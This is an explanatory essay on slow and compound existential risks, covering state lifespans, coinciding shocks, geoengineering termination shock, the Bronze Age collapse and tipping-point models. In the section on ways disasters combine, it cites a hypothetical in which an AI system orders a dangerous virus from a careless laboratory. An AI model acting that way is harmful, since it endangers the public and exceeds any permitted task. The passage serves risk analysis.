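### Why slow threats get less attention

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, complain that research on existential risk has concentrated on "one-hit-KO" events such as a global nuclear war. They borrow a formula from the study of ordinary disasters:

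existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Researchers have mostly looked for hazards big enough to end humanity on their own. Liu and his co-authors accept that such hazards exist, and that vulnerability would matter little if a physics experiment destroyed the Earth. But they argue that the risk can also be high when a modest hazard strikes an extremely vulnerable humanity. They call the slow, complicated endings that could result "boring apocalypses".

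They sort vulnerabilities by how people come to have them. Some are part of being human, such as the need to eat regularly. Others come from omission, like the lack of a warning system for supervolcanoes, or from negligence, like the spread of the same few crops across the world. A few are deliberate, as when nuclear powers keep missiles ready to launch on warning. They accept some danger of an accidental war because weapons that could never be launched would not deter an attack.

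Liu and colleagues argue that slow threats get overlooked partly because researchers look for a discrete event that leads quickly to extinction. Politicians may also choose a simple technical remedy to avoid more difficult reforms, and the resulting safety might be only "symbolic". Preventing a pandemic would be a historic achievement, they write, but a hollow one if social strife or the collapse of ecosystems wiped out humanity a few decades later. People also tolerate known dangers for reasons of their own. After Hurricane Katrina, the American government spent billions on rebuilding New Orleans, although the city would remain unsafe even with better defences.

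Their paper does not estimate how likely a boring apocalypse is, so it cannot show that researchers have their priorities wrong. The historians it quotes also disagree about how quickly civilisations collapse. Jared Diamond describes a slow process, but Niall Ferguson and Ronald Wright think that civilisations often fall suddenly. Liu and colleagues hold that even a vulnerable system needs a trigger to collapse, though the trigger could be a string of events too small for anyone to notice. Most of their cases are therefore declines that leave a system vulnerable to a shock, even a tiny one.

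The philosopher Karin Kuhlemann offers a more psychological explanation. Her *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit* (2019) divides catastrophic risks into "sexy" and "unsexy" ones. As Nathaniel Cooke's *A Gentle Introduction to Risk Frameworks Beyond Forecasting* summarises the contrast, a sexy risk belongs to an established discipline, as asteroids belong to astronomy. It strikes within hours or at most a few years, and advanced technology is its cause, its cure or both, which appeals to our high opinion of what humans can do. An unsexy risk falls between disciplines and builds up through gradual damage to things people share. Ordinary behaviour causes it, so preventing it may require people to live differently.

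Unsexy risks are hard to study, explain and fund. People also revise their idea of what is normal as conditions get worse, which is the "creeping normalcy" of Kuhlemann's title. In the talk *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks* she adds that people tend to play such problems down or treat them as something else. The astronomer Martin Rees writes in his preface to *The Era of Global Risk* that politicians prepare for floods and terrorist attacks, which may come soon and in their own country, but have little incentive to deal with a global threat that will do its worst after they have left office.

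Kuhlemann's main example is overpopulation. Cooke notes that the vast majority of researchers on global catastrophes do not take it seriously. They may be biased, as Kuhlemann argues, or they may have considered the threat and found it weak, so neglect alone is not evidence that a danger is existential. Slow threats are not always neglected, either. Climate change fits Kuhlemann's description of an unsexy risk well, yet a commenter on Cooke's text points out that it already attracts a great deal of money. Leaders surveyed for the World Economic Forum's 2022 report on global risks ranked environmental dangers as the five most critical over the next ten years, though people may know about a slow threat and still not do enough about it.

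### How long endings have taken

An informal tally on an online forum used encyclopaedias to estimate how long empires took to decline. It measured from the last period in which each empire flourished to the earliest and latest dates at which that empire could plausibly be called finished, which gave a low and a high guess for the length of its decline. Most empires declined slowly, over years, decades or centuries, though recent ones seemed to decline faster than ancient ones.

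The same tally gave these rough durations for the five great mass extinctions:

| Mass extinction | Estimated length |
|---|---|
| End-Ordovician | about 30 million years |
| Late Devonian | 500,000 to 25 million years |
| End-Permian | 200,000 to 15 million years |
| End-Triassic | under 10,000 years |
| End-Cretaceous | 1,000 to 71,000 years |

It estimated that the Neanderthals, a species closer to our own, took 17,000 to 24,000 years to decline from their peak population to their disappearance.

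The compiler had low confidence in all this, with good reason. Historians argue about when Rome fell, and about whether "fell" is the right word. Measuring from the last period of flourishing also makes declines look long. If an empire passed its peak, stayed stable for a century and then lost a war, the method counts a hundred years of decline.

The fossil record is too coarse to show fast extinctions. A species that vanished in ten years can look just like one that took ten thousand. The length of a mass extinction also measures how long many species took to die out, not how long any one of them took, and some researchers divide the Late Devonian extinction into as many as seven separate events. Even recent declines can be hard to time. Nobody knows when the numbers of the desert rat-kangaroo, a small Australian marsupial, began to fall. The tally gives it a decline of 100 to 160 years,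 counted from the first recorded encounter in the early 1840s to either the last sighting in 1935 or 1994, when it was first pronounced extinct.

Several people replied that fallen empires are a poor guide to modern dangers because they had no nuclear or engineered biological weapons. The objection is right about those weapons, since we can't infer how long a nuclear war would last from how long Rome took to decline. But new weapons add fast ways for a civilisation to end without removing slow ones such as soil erosion. The apparent speeding-up of decline is a more general problem for the tally. If declines have become shorter because armies, goods and ideas now travel faster, an average over thousands of years will overstate how long the next one would take.

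The answer also depends on which events one counts. Steinhardt looked for events that killed at least 1% of the world's population in less than a decade, and found eleven since 1500, all of them wars, famines or epidemics. None killed much more than 3%. His list has no slow disasters because the time limit excludes them. Similarly, a list of declining empires will include few sudden collapses if it measures each decline from the empire's peak. We can't use either list to judge whether a fast or a slow end is more likely for humanity.

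### Do states weaken with age?

A better test of slow decline is whether old states are more likely to fail than young ones. Survival analysis, a method from medicine and engineering, estimates the hazard rate h(t), the chance that a state t years old will end in the next year. If age makes no difference, h(t) is constant. At a constant 0.5%, the average state lasts 200 years, but one that has already lasted 200 years will, on average, last another 200. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports an average lifespan of about two centuries, but that average alone would not show that states become more likely to fail as they age, which would require h(t) to rise.

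An earlier study by Samuel Arbesman of 42 ancient empires found that an empire's risk of ending did not rise with age. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) analysed 324 premodern states from the MOROS database and 291 political units from the Seshat database. In both, the risk of ending rose steeply for roughly the first two centuries and then levelled off. The human risk of death rises more sharply with age, doubling about every six or seven years.

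Ageing may weaken states even more than the curve suggests. Fragile states tend to fail early, which by itself would make the average risk fall with age, yet the risk rose. The plateau after two centuries might mean that states stop weakening, or that they keep weakening while the weakest drop out.

Part of the rise could also come from how the researchers chose their cases. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) counts a government as a state only if its institutions could work without relying on the ruler's charisma. A kingdom that fell apart when its founder died might therefore be missing from the data, and short-lived states in general leave fewer records. Leaving out these early failures would make young states look safer than they were.

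The database is also a poor guide to how long a collapse takes. It gives rough dates for processes that may have lasted decades, such as the fall of the Bronze Age states around 1177 BC. Kemp and his collaborator left out 30 societies, including the Maya and the Indus Valley civilisation, because their dates or their status as states were too uncertain. These may include some of the slowest endings. The "end" of a state can also mean anything from the ruin of its institutions to Rome's change from republic to empire or a new dynasty, which was no catastrophe for most subjects.

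More direct evidence of failing repair comes from the maize-farming Pueblo societies of what is now the south-western United States. They went through crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, in which population and harvests fell and violence rose. Resilience reports that recovery was slower each time. Many complex systems also recover more slowly before a large change. Four crises in one region can't establish a general law, but they show what failing repair would look like.

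Other studies suggest that states weaken in different ways. *Cliophysics*, an analysis of political systems in modern Africa, found that the risk of a change in how a country is governed was high at first, then steady, and then high again in some countries, but followed other patterns elsewhere. Such a change is far milder than collapse, but the high early risk is the opposite of what Scheffer and colleagues found in premodern states.

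*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (2022) simulated the history of the Old World. In this model, populations grow until there are too few elite positions for everyone who wants one, and the state breaks down. The first states took about 500 years to break down, while their successors, which started with larger populations, took about 200. About 30% of the simulated states ended this way, and growing neighbours annexed the rest. The largest empires all broke down from within, because few rivals were strong enough to invade them.

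### Regional collapse and global decline

None of these collapses wiped out humanity, and many did not wipe out even the people whose society collapsed. Pueblo communities still live in the south-western United States. Some collapses may have left most people better off. One calculation puts wealth inequality in the late Western Roman Empire at three-quarters of the theoretical maximum, so ordinary subjects had less to lose than the emperor.

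Regional collapses did so little lasting harm to humanity partly because people could leave, and neighbours could move in or keep alive the skills that others had lost. Liu and colleagues point out that the world's once separate civilisations have merged, so what used to ruin one region might now ruin all of them. A global civilisation has no neighbour that could conquer it, but also none that could take over its territory and carry on if it collapsed. If the simulation is any guide, the greatest risk to it would be internal.

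The merger is far from complete, though. The world's many subsistence farmers would not all suffer equally from a decline in world trade or government. So the historical record is fairly strong evidence against slow extinction, but much weaker evidence against a global decline from which nobody recovers.

### Would there be time to respond?

If humanity were set to dwindle over several centuries, it would have that long to change course. On this view, fast threats deserve more attention because nobody can correct them partway through.

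Some history supports the idea that slow decline gives people time to respond. Nine of the ten twentieth-century famines that each killed at least 0.1% of the world's population came in the first half of the century. Steinhardt thinks better food production and storage plausibly explain the change. Cheaper renewable energy has made the worst scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions less likely. In both cases people had decades to invent things, build them and learn from mistakes, which they would not have during a nuclear war.

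But people can also waste decades. In 1988 an international conference in Toronto compared the risks of climate change to those of global nuclear war. Thirty-five years later, in his chapter in *The Era of Global Risk*, Kemp reported that emissions in 2030 would be 13.7% higher than in 2010 even if governments kept all their Paris Agreement pledges. He blamed the delay mainly on the fossil-fuel industry and on wealthy people who profit from it.

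The time for action may also run out long before the harm arrives. Kemp expects that about 2°C of warming would make the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet irreversible. The ice would melt slowly, but cooling the planet back to its present temperature would not restore it.

The argument from time is weakest when the power to respond is itself declining, because waiting then makes the task larger and leaves fewer people and resources to do it. In the toy model at the start, the society could have stopped its decline in the first year by cutting the yearly damage from 6 units to 5, a reduction of 17%. After twenty years, with 67 units of capacity left, it could rebuild only 3.3 units a year, so it would have to cut the damage by 44%. After thirty years it would have to cut the damage by 72%.

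Real societies don't have to rebuild a fixed share of what they have. In the twentieth year, the model society could also save itself by raising that share from 5% to 9%, if its members could still agree to do so. Some old states did something similar. The University of Exeter's announcement of the study by Scheffer and colleagues mentions societies that survived crises and lasted much longer, but only by reinventing themselves.

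Whether extra time helps therefore depends on which capacities are failing. A country with a working government can pay farmers to restore exhausted soils, import food in the meantime and try another plan if the first fails. But another fifty years may only make the repair more expensive if the country's people no longer trust the government, its experts have left and its neighbours are in the same condition.

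## Perfect storms: how likely it is that disasters coincide

Two disasters at once are rarer than one alone. Ord makes this point in *The Precipice*, as *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* reports, and simple arithmetic bears him out. Suppose that two disasters each have a 1% chance of striking in a given century and that neither affects the other. The chance that both strike in that century is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

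or 0.01%. The chance that exactly one of them strikes is 1.98%, almost two hundred times as high.

But the two disasters may not be independent. If the first raised the chance of the second to 30%, the chance of both would be 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.3%, thirty times the earlier figure. A nuclear war might raise the chance of a deadly epidemic, because it would wreck hospitals and water supplies and drive people into crowded camps.

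Even then, exactly one disaster has a probability of 1.69%, so it remains more than five times as likely as both. But how often disasters come is only half of the matter, since two together may be far more destructive than one. Let x be the chance that a single disaster ends humanity's future, and y the chance that the pair does. The pair contributes more to existential risk if

0.3% × y > 1.69% × x

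which means that y must be more than 5.6 times x. If the disasters were independent, y would have to be 198 times x. For a disaster that almost never kills everyone by itself, a ratio of six doesn't seem demanding, though nobody has measured it.

In a comment replying to the talk, Ord said that he starts with the simplest model and adds complexity only to correct a glaring fault, partly because other people can check a simple argument more easily. Treating dangers as independent is a fair starting point, but it is a glaring fault where there is a known reason for one to bring on another.

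### Chance, triggers and common causes

Two disasters in the same century may strike decades apart. If each strikes at a random time within the hundred years, the chance that they come within ten years of each other is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. So if two unrelated disasters each have a 1% chance of happening in a century, the chance that both happen in that century and within ten years of each other is about 0.002%. Allowing for timing matters less when one disaster sets off the other, since the second would then usually follow soon after the first.

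But the more possible disasters there are, the more likely it is that some of them will coincide. Ten independent disasters form 45 pairs. If each disaster has a 1% chance of striking per century, the chance that at least two strike in the same century is 0.43%, compared with 0.01% for one particular pair. Studying only the most alarming pair would therefore miss most of these coincidences.

Disasters can also coincide because something else makes both more likely. Suppose that one century in ten is a bad one, with weak governments and hostile great powers. Each disaster has a 5.5% chance of striking in a bad century and a 0.5% chance in any other, so its average chance is still 1%. The probability that both strike in the same century is then

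0.1 × 0.055² + 0.9 × 0.005² = 0.0325%

which is more than three times the figure for independent disasters, although neither causes the other. Homer-Dixon and colleagues have this kind of overlap in mind when they object to the phrase "perfect storm".

Some links between disasters make them less likely to coincide. For example, a war that grounded the world's airlines would slow the spread of a new disease. Estimating the chance of a coincidence therefore requires knowing how the particular disasters affect each other, and a general belief that the world is interconnected isn't enough.

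### How recovery time changes the odds

A country with a year's grain in store can survive one failed harvest. If another harvest fails before the country has refilled its stores, people starve. How often this happens depends on how often harvests fail and how long refilling takes.

To put this in general terms, let shocks arrive at random at an average rate of r per year, and let each one weaken the world for w years. Suppose that the world can survive any number of separate shocks but not k that overlap. A new shock is fatal if at least k − 1 others struck during the previous w years. Fatal clusters therefore arrive at a rate of about

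r × P(at least k − 1 shocks in the previous w years)

The number of shocks in w years follows a Poisson distribution with mean m = r × w. This is the standard distribution for events that occur independently at a steady average rate. When k is 3, the probability in the formula is 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m).

The table uses r = 0.05, or one shock every twenty years on average, and k = 3. These values are invented.

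| Recovery time | Chance of at least two earlier shocks still unhealed | Fatal clusters per year | Average wait until the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.6% | 0.0013 | about 890 years |
| 10 years | 9.0% | 0.0045 | about 305 years |
| 20 years | 26.4% | 0.0132 | about 130 years |

The shocks are equally frequent in all three rows, but fatal clusters are more than three times as common when recovery takes ten years instead of five. The average waits are longer than the rates alone would imply, because the simple formula includes clusters that occur after the world is already lost, such as when a fourth shock closely follows a fatal third. The formula is a good approximation only when clusters are rare.

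When m is small, the rate is close to

r^k × w^(k−1) ÷ (k − 1)!

When a fatal cluster takes three shocks, the rate of such clusters therefore rises almost in proportion to the cube of the total number of shocks and the square of the recovery time. Starting from the ten-year case, halving the recovery time cuts the rate from 0.0045 to 0.0013, while halving the number of shocks cuts it to about 0.0007. For catastrophes caused by a single event, halving the number of such events halves the risk, and faster recovery makes no difference because nobody is left to recover.

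Steinhardt's eleven great wars, famines and epidemics since 1500 work out at roughly one every fifty years, rather than one every twenty. At that rate, with a recovery time of ten years, three would overlap about once in 2,900 years. Even three might not be fatal to humanity, since none of the eleven killed much more than 3% of the world's population. The First World War and the influenza of 1918 did overlap, and troop movements helped spread the disease, but the world's population was soon growing again.

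The model treats all shocks as equal, with the same recovery time. In reality, engineers can restore a power station within months, but a country that has lost a generation of doctors may need decades to train another. The model also leaves out the possibility that one shock triggers another or that several share a cause. If shocks cluster, three will overlap more often than the formula predicts, even when their average rate is the same.

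### Hits that never heal

Some damage is permanent, and its effect on risk resembles the development of cancer. In 1954, Peter Armitage and Richard Doll noticed that death rates from many cancers rise roughly with the sixth power of age, so that a person of 80 is about 2⁶, or 64, times as likely to die of such a cancer in a given year as a person of 40. They explained this by supposing that a cell becomes cancerous only after about seven changes, none of which it can undo. If n changes must happen in order, at low yearly rates u₁ to uₙ, the risk at age t is about

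u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ × t^(n−1) ÷ (n − 1)!

With seven changes, the risk rises with the sixth power of age, because an older cell has had more time to collect the first six changes and then needs only one more.

The same reasoning applies to a world that never recovers from shocks and is destroyed by the third. Under the earlier assumption of one shock every twenty years, the yearly risk to a world that has survived so far is about 0.4% after ten years, 1% after twenty and 2% after forty. It keeps rising towards 5%, the yearly rate of shocks, because almost every world that survives for a very long time has already had two shocks, and the next will destroy it. If the damage from each shock lasted only ten years, the yearly risk would stay below 0.5% however old the world became.

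Scheffer and colleagues found a similarly shaped curve for premodern states. This fits the idea that states accumulate damage they cannot repair, though it doesn't rule out other explanations.

Humanity can recover from some losses but not others. The cold of a nuclear winter would lift after about ten years, but extinct species don't return and burned coal can't be used again. The balance between the two kinds of loss affects how reassuring humanity's long record of survival is. If humanity recovers from its losses, that record is good evidence that a fatal cluster of natural shocks is rare. If it doesn't, the risk today may be higher than it has ever been, and the bounds of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues do not apply.

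### Three ways for disasters to combine

The models so far show only that shocks overlap. A short essay on an online forum describes three forms of "combination existential risk", which differ in what one disaster contributes to another.

In the first form, several forces reduce the population one after another. The essay's example is a nuclear war that kills everyone outside New Zealand. The New Zealanders struggle to adapt, and then a serious pandemic and several natural disasters reduce their numbers further. Eventually there are too few people to find partners or do all the work needed to survive, so the population keeps shrinking even without further disasters. Biologists call this an Allee effect.

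The later disasters do not have to be rare. For survivors confined to one country, a regional epidemic or eruption could be enough. The probability of the first global catastrophe should therefore be multiplied by the chance that something much more ordinary strikes the survivors before they have spread out again, not by the probability of a second global catastrophe. The chance of a more ordinary disaster could be quite high if the survivors took centuries to spread out.

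In the second form, one event causes another that is destructive enough by itself. For example, climate change might increase international tension until a world war annihilates humanity. If the war would have done so even in a world undamaged by climate change, it is a one-hit catastrophe, and climate change has only made it more likely.

The third form requires two failures. In the essay's example, an AI system somewhat more intelligent than people orders a dangerous virus from a biology laboratory, and the laboratory fails to recognise what it is making. The essay stresses that the AI system is not powerful enough to succeed without the laboratory's mistake.

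The laboratory's carelessness may last for years before anybody exploits it, so the disaster doesn't require an improbable coincidence. If half of all laboratories are careless, and the AI system picks one at random, the disaster is half as likely as the order for the virus. Many of the vulnerabilities that Liu and colleagues list, such as the world's dependence on a few crops, are also long-lasting. When a weakness is permanent, a disaster that requires both that weakness and a rare hazard is about as likely as the hazard itself.

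The essay supports the general idea with examples of endangered animals. Poaching and habitat loss both threaten rhinos. The black-footed ferret lost much of its habitat and also most of its prey, the prairie dog, which hunting and plague had reduced. These cases show that several pressures can together push a species towards extinction. They are weak evidence about how often rare disasters coincide, because poaching and land clearing go on for decades and are almost certain to overlap. Humans also cause both, and no other species threatens humanity in this way. The essay partly acknowledges this when it says that hunting and habitat loss are not serious dangers for people.

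### The double catastrophe

People could create a dangerous link between disasters by trying to prevent one of them. *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) examines in detail the case of interrupted geoengineering that Baum's later review mentions. In its scenario, governments fail to reduce greenhouse gas emissions and instead spray reflective particles into the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere above the weather. The spraying might cost only several billion dollars a year and could begin within about ten years.

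The particles drift towards the poles and fall out of the stratosphere within about five years, so somebody has to keep replacing them. Greenhouse gases meanwhile keep accumulating. If the spraying stopped, the warming the particles had masked would arrive at about 2 °C per decade, ten times the rate when Baum and colleagues were writing. Researchers call this a termination shock. If emissions continued, the shock would be worse the longer the spraying had lasted.

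Governments would have strong reasons to continue solar geoengineering, so a termination shock is unlikely in an otherwise healthy world. It becomes likely if another catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, destroys their ability to continue. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* uses this example against Ord's point, because for this danger two catastrophes together may be more likely than one alone.

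How large the first catastrophe would have to be depends on who does the spraying. If one country acted alone, a local epidemic or a change of government might be enough to stop it, but societies elsewhere would remain intact and could take over the work or phase it out slowly. A broad coalition would be much harder to stop. Baum and colleagues think that neither the Second World War nor the combination of the First World War and the 1918 influenza would have been large enough, because the United States and other industrial countries kept most of their technical capacity. If a coalition's programme did fail, the survivors of an enormous disaster would also have to face the warming.

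These survivors would probably live in isolated farming regions, where harvests would already be falling as fuel and fertiliser ran out. Heatwaves would then destroy some crops, although people could store food in good years or trade with luckier neighbours. Baum and colleagues consider the speed of the warming more dangerous than the heat. The crop that suits the local climate might change every few years. Without forecasts, farmers would not know which one to plant, and they might not have the seeds. In the worst case, no available crop would suit a given growing season.

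They say that they cannot rule out extinction, but they do not claim that it would follow. They also say that survivors might adapt and rebuild, and that practically nobody has studied how a collapsed society would cope with rapid warming. Rodriguez's arguments for the survival of scattered groups still apply, but with less force, since all the groups would face the warming at once.

Other researchers doubt that the first step is likely. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that backup equipment and an agreement among a few powerful countries would protect the spraying against all but the most extreme catastrophes. The particles linger for months, which leaves some time to restart the spraying. More recent cost estimates of 10 to 20 billion dollars a year for each degree of cooling are higher than those in *Double Catastrophe*, but one large country could still pay. *Economic assessment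 of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* (SRM stands for solar radiation modification) describes a continuing debate over how serious and manageable a termination shock would be. It also mentions that the sudden warming might thaw permafrost or disrupt Atlantic Ocean circulation, which would add to the damage.

Should governments then avoid geoengineering? For Baum and colleagues, the decision turns on whether it makes the permanent loss of advanced civilisation more or less likely. A simplified version of their comparison uses three quantities. Let q be the probability in the next century of a collapse large enough to stop the spraying, d the amount by which a termination shock raises the chance that such a collapse is permanent, and m the existential risk from climate change that the spraying removes. Geoengineering adds to the total risk if

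q × d > m

Ord puts the existential risk from climate change at 0.1%. If geoengineering removed all of that risk, and d were ten percentage points (an invented figure), geoengineering would increase the total risk whenever q exceeded 1%. If d were one percentage point, q would have to exceed 10%. This calculation leaves out a benefit that Baum and colleagues mention, which is that a society spared the harm of gradual warming might be stronger when the collapse came. Scientific American's *When Global Catastrophes Collide*, a plain-language account of the scenario, concludes that researchers can answer such questions only by studying the catastrophes together.

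### When one disaster softens another

Two catastrophes may not be worse than one if nuclear war coincides with an end to geoengineering. Smoke from burning cities would cool the planet and the end of geoengineering would warm it, so the two effects might partly cancel. Baum and colleagues noted this in 2013, but they expected rapid cooling from the soot and then rapid warming in its aftermath, and thought this sequence might be as hard to survive as the original scenario, or harder.

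Futerman (2022) put rough numbers on the combination in an online discussion group about geoengineering. The calculation uses radiative forcing, the change in the balance between the energy the Earth receives and the energy it gives off, in watts per square metre. A regional nuclear war puts five million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere, with a forcing of −15 at first, which fades by a factor of e (about 2.718) every 4.6 years. Before the war, geoengineering provides a forcing of −4. After it the spraying stops, and this cooling fades by the same factor every year. If s is the number of years since the war, the forcings are

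without geoengineering: −15 × e^(−s/4.6)

with geoengineering: −15 × e^(−s/4.6) − 4 × e^(−s)

Immediately after the war, both worlds are at −15 relative to what they were used to. One year later, the change is about −12.1 in the world without geoengineering but only −9.5 in the other, because most of the old particles have gone and their loss offsets some of the soot's effect. The shock is therefore about a fifth smaller (Futerman gives 17%, from rounded numbers). Futerman said the result seemed to count against the double catastrophe, and asked others to point out any mistakes.

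The benefit appears only if we measure the change from the climate before the war. In absolute terms, the geoengineered world is the colder of the two throughout, since it has some leftover particles as well as the soot. Both the change and the cold itself matter to farmers, because they have chosen crops for the climate they know and because crops can't grow in frozen fields.

The softening doesn't last over a longer run of the same equations. About six years after the war, the forcing in the geoengineered world rises past its pre-war level and continues towards 4 watts per square metre above it, while the world without geoengineering returns to its pre-war state. From about the ninth year, the geoengineered world is further from its pre-war state than the other world is. Geoengineering would therefore make the sudden cold somewhat milder but then add a sudden warming, which is close to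 what Baum and colleagues described.

These are changes in forcing and do not translate directly into temperature, as Futerman points out. The oceans take years to warm or cool, which would smooth both swings. Alan Robock, a climate scientist who studies nuclear winter, replied in the same discussion that a nuclear war would be far worse than any effect of geoengineering or of ending it, and that long-lasting soot would overwhelm the shorter-lived particles. He may well be right about the first years after a war between the United States and Russia. His reply is less relevant to the period after the soot clears, when the masked warming would still arrive.

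A more precise answer is a long way off. According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), gaps in the data and models prevent precise estimates of the effects of any given nuclear war, even without geoengineering. Still, the example shows that a second catastrophe does not always make things worse. Whether it does depends on the kind of damage and its timing.

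### Do shocks now coincide more often?

Many writers on the "polycrisis", a tangle of crises that do more harm together than they would separately, assume that shocks are becoming more frequent and more likely to coincide. Delannoy, Verzier and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dynamics of the polycrisis*, using records from several existing databases that covered 175 countries between 1970 and 2019. They sorted the shocks into six categories: climatic, geophysical, ecological, economic, technological and conflict. For each country and year, they counted every pair of different shocks. A country with a flood, a currency crisis and an epidemic in 1991 would add three pairs to that year's total.

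The number of pairs of shocks rose markedly until about 2000, then levelled off or fell, depending on the region. Asia had the sharpest rise and came close to 1.75% of the theoretical maximum, which would require every country to suffer every type of shock every year. The other regions peaked between 0.5% and 1%. Climatic shocks often occurred in the same year as technological ones, such as industrial accidents, and both often occurred alongside conflict.

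Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Shocks and polycrises* (2025), a news story about the study, calls the clustering "a warning signal". The researchers are more careful, saying that two shocks in the same country and year need not be related, and that their results challenge the belief in a steady increase.

Even the rise before 2000 may be partly due to governments and aid agencies becoming better at recording disasters. The count of pairs exaggerates any such improvement. If a country went from recording four types of shock in a year to recording eight, its number of pairs would rise from six to 28, even if the shocks themselves had not changed. Delannoy and colleagues think that more systematic recording after 2000 may also explain why the count stopped rising. Their data on failures of food production end in 2013, which would tend to lower the count in the last years.

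For global catastrophes, a greater limitation is that the researchers don't weight shocks by size. The main disaster database includes any event that kills ten people or affects a hundred. They had to leave out deaths and financial losses because the records were too inconsistent, so a minor flood counts as much as a devastating one. They also count shocks as coinciding only if they fall in the same calendar year, which excludes a war in December followed by a famine in January. A society may need ten years to recover from a bad shock, and the overlaps that matter for a fatal cluster are those within that recovery period.

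Detecting real clustering would require comparing the number of pairs with the number expected by chance. If floods strike a country in half of all years and currency crises in a tenth, the two will fall in the same year about once every twenty years even if they are unconnected. Only a higher rate would suggest that one triggers the other or that they share a cause. The study is therefore useful evidence against the simple claim that coincidences keep becoming more common, but it does not show whether a worldwide perfect storm has become more likely.

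### The end of the Bronze Age

In the thirteenth century BC, a network of states traded copper, tin, grain and luxury goods around the eastern Mediterranean. By about 1150 BC, much of this network had collapsed. The Hittite Empire in what is now Turkey had broken up, the palaces of Mycenaean Greece lay in ruins, and the people of Ugarit, a rich port on the Syrian coast, had abandoned their burnt city. Greeks lost the use of writing for about four centuries. Egypt survived but never regained its former power.

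The archaeologist Eric Cline popularised the view that this was a perfect storm. In his book *1177 B.C.*, he argues that drought, famine, earthquakes, invasion and internal revolt struck within a fairly short time, and that the states could have survived any one of them but not all of them together. As Arnscheidt and colleagues mention, Kemp and Cline re-examined the case in 2022 using the three patterns that Homer-Dixon and colleagues had described in modern crises.

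There is evidence for several of the shocks. An Egyptian pharaoh recorded that he had sent grain to keep the Hittites alive. The last king of Ugarit wrote that enemy ships had burnt his towns while his own troops and fleet were away. Tree rings from central Turkey show a severe drought from about 1198 to 1196 BC, around the time the Hittites left their capital. Earthquakes may have damaged walls at several Greek sites, although archaeologists disagree about some cases.

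Establishing that the shocks overlapped is harder. Archaeologists can often date a burnt layer only to within a few decades. If shocks arrive once every twenty years on average, as in the model above, the chance that at least three fall within a given ten-year period is only 1.4%, but for a fifty-year period it is 46%. Without knowing whether a drought, an earthquake and a raid came within ten years of each other or within fifty, archaeologists cannot distinguish a remarkable coincidence from ordinary bad luck. The same difficulty affects the volcanic eruptions and the asteroid impact at the end of the Cretaceous, on a much longer timescale.

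Historians also know the outcome before they look for its causes. Droughts, earthquakes and raids had struck the region in earlier centuries, and its states usually survived. To show that the combination of shocks caused the collapse, historians would have to find other times when similar shocks coincided and check how often states collapsed. The records for earlier centuries are too sparse for a fair comparison.

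Scholars also disagree about the extent of the destruction. The archaeologist Jesse Millek re-examined the sites that earlier writers had listed as destroyed around 1200 BC and concluded that many of the supposed destructions had happened at another time or not at all. Some places also fared better than others. The Phoenician cities on the coast of Lebanon recovered well and later traded across the Mediterranean, and many Greek villagers kept farming after the palaces were gone. The collapse ended several states and the network that joined them, but it did not come close to ending humanity.

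The most important disagreement is over how many of the shocks were separate. Drought can cause famine, hungry people may revolt or migrate, and some of the migrants may become raiders. If all of this happened around 1200 BC, most of the disasters had one cause, and multiplying the probabilities of drought, famine, revolt and invasion as if they were independent would make the collapse look far less likely than it was. Earthquakes would still have been a separate misfortune, but for the other disasters the question would be why this drought did so much more damage than earlier ones, rather than why so many disasters came at once.

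## Last straws and cascades: how a small trigger can bring down a large system

The second drought at Caracol may have been a last straw, since war and inequality had already divided the city. A small trigger can also do great harm by starting a cascade. Last straws and cascades often occur together, because the damage from a last straw usually has to spread before it can bring down anything large.

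### A model of the last straw

Let x be the condition of a system, for instance how well a society feeds and governs itself. Let m be the support that keeps it in good condition, such as fertile soil or public trust. One of the simplest models of a system that can collapse is

dx/dt = m + x − x³

The left side is the speed at which the condition changes, so the system is at rest wherever the right side is zero. If m is 0, there are three such points. The system is healthy at x = 1 and has collapsed at x = −1, and the threshold is between them at x = 0. A system slightly above the threshold climbs back to 1, and one slightly below it sinks to −1.

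Arnscheidt and colleagues picture this as a ball in one of two valleys with a hill between them. A shock pushes the ball up the side of its valley. If the ball gets over the top, it rolls down the other side without another push. When support declines, the healthy valley becomes shallower and the hilltop moves closer to the ball.

| Support m | Healthy condition | Threshold | Smallest shock that tips the system |
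|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| below −0.385 | none | none | no shock needed |

The system's condition is a poor guide to how fragile it is. Between the first row and the third, the condition falls by 37%, but the largest shock the system can survive shrinks by 89%. At the end, a further cut in support of only 0.08 removes three-quarters of the remaining margin. At m = −0.385, the healthy state and the threshold meet and disappear, and the system then collapses without any shock.

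Small shocks are usually more common than large ones, so a shrinking margin greatly shortens the expected wait for a fatal shock. As an invented example, suppose a shock of size 1 or more comes once in 1,000 years, and each halving of that minimum size makes shocks four times as frequent. A shock big enough to tip the system then comes once in 1,000 years at m = 0, once in 200 years at m = −0.30 and once in 11 years at m = −0.38.

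The collapse is also hard to reverse, so a modest shock could do permanent harm. At m = 0 the collapsed state is as stable as the healthy one, so restoring support to its old level doesn't bring the system back. Support would have to rise above +0.385, well beyond what kept the system healthy before.

Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" risk from AI would follow the same pattern of long erosion followed by a modest trigger. But nobody has measured m for a society, let alone the world, or shown that global civilisation has a second stable state it could fall into.

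### Why recovery slows near the threshold

After a small shock, the model system returns to health at a speed that depends on how steep the valley is. The time it takes for the damage to shrink by a factor of e is

recovery time = 1 ÷ (3x² − 1)

where x is the healthy condition. This gives 0.5 units of time at m = 0, 1.2 at m = −0.30 and 5.3 at m = −0.38. At the point where the healthy state disappears, x² is exactly one-third and the recovery time becomes infinite. Researchers call this critical slowing down.

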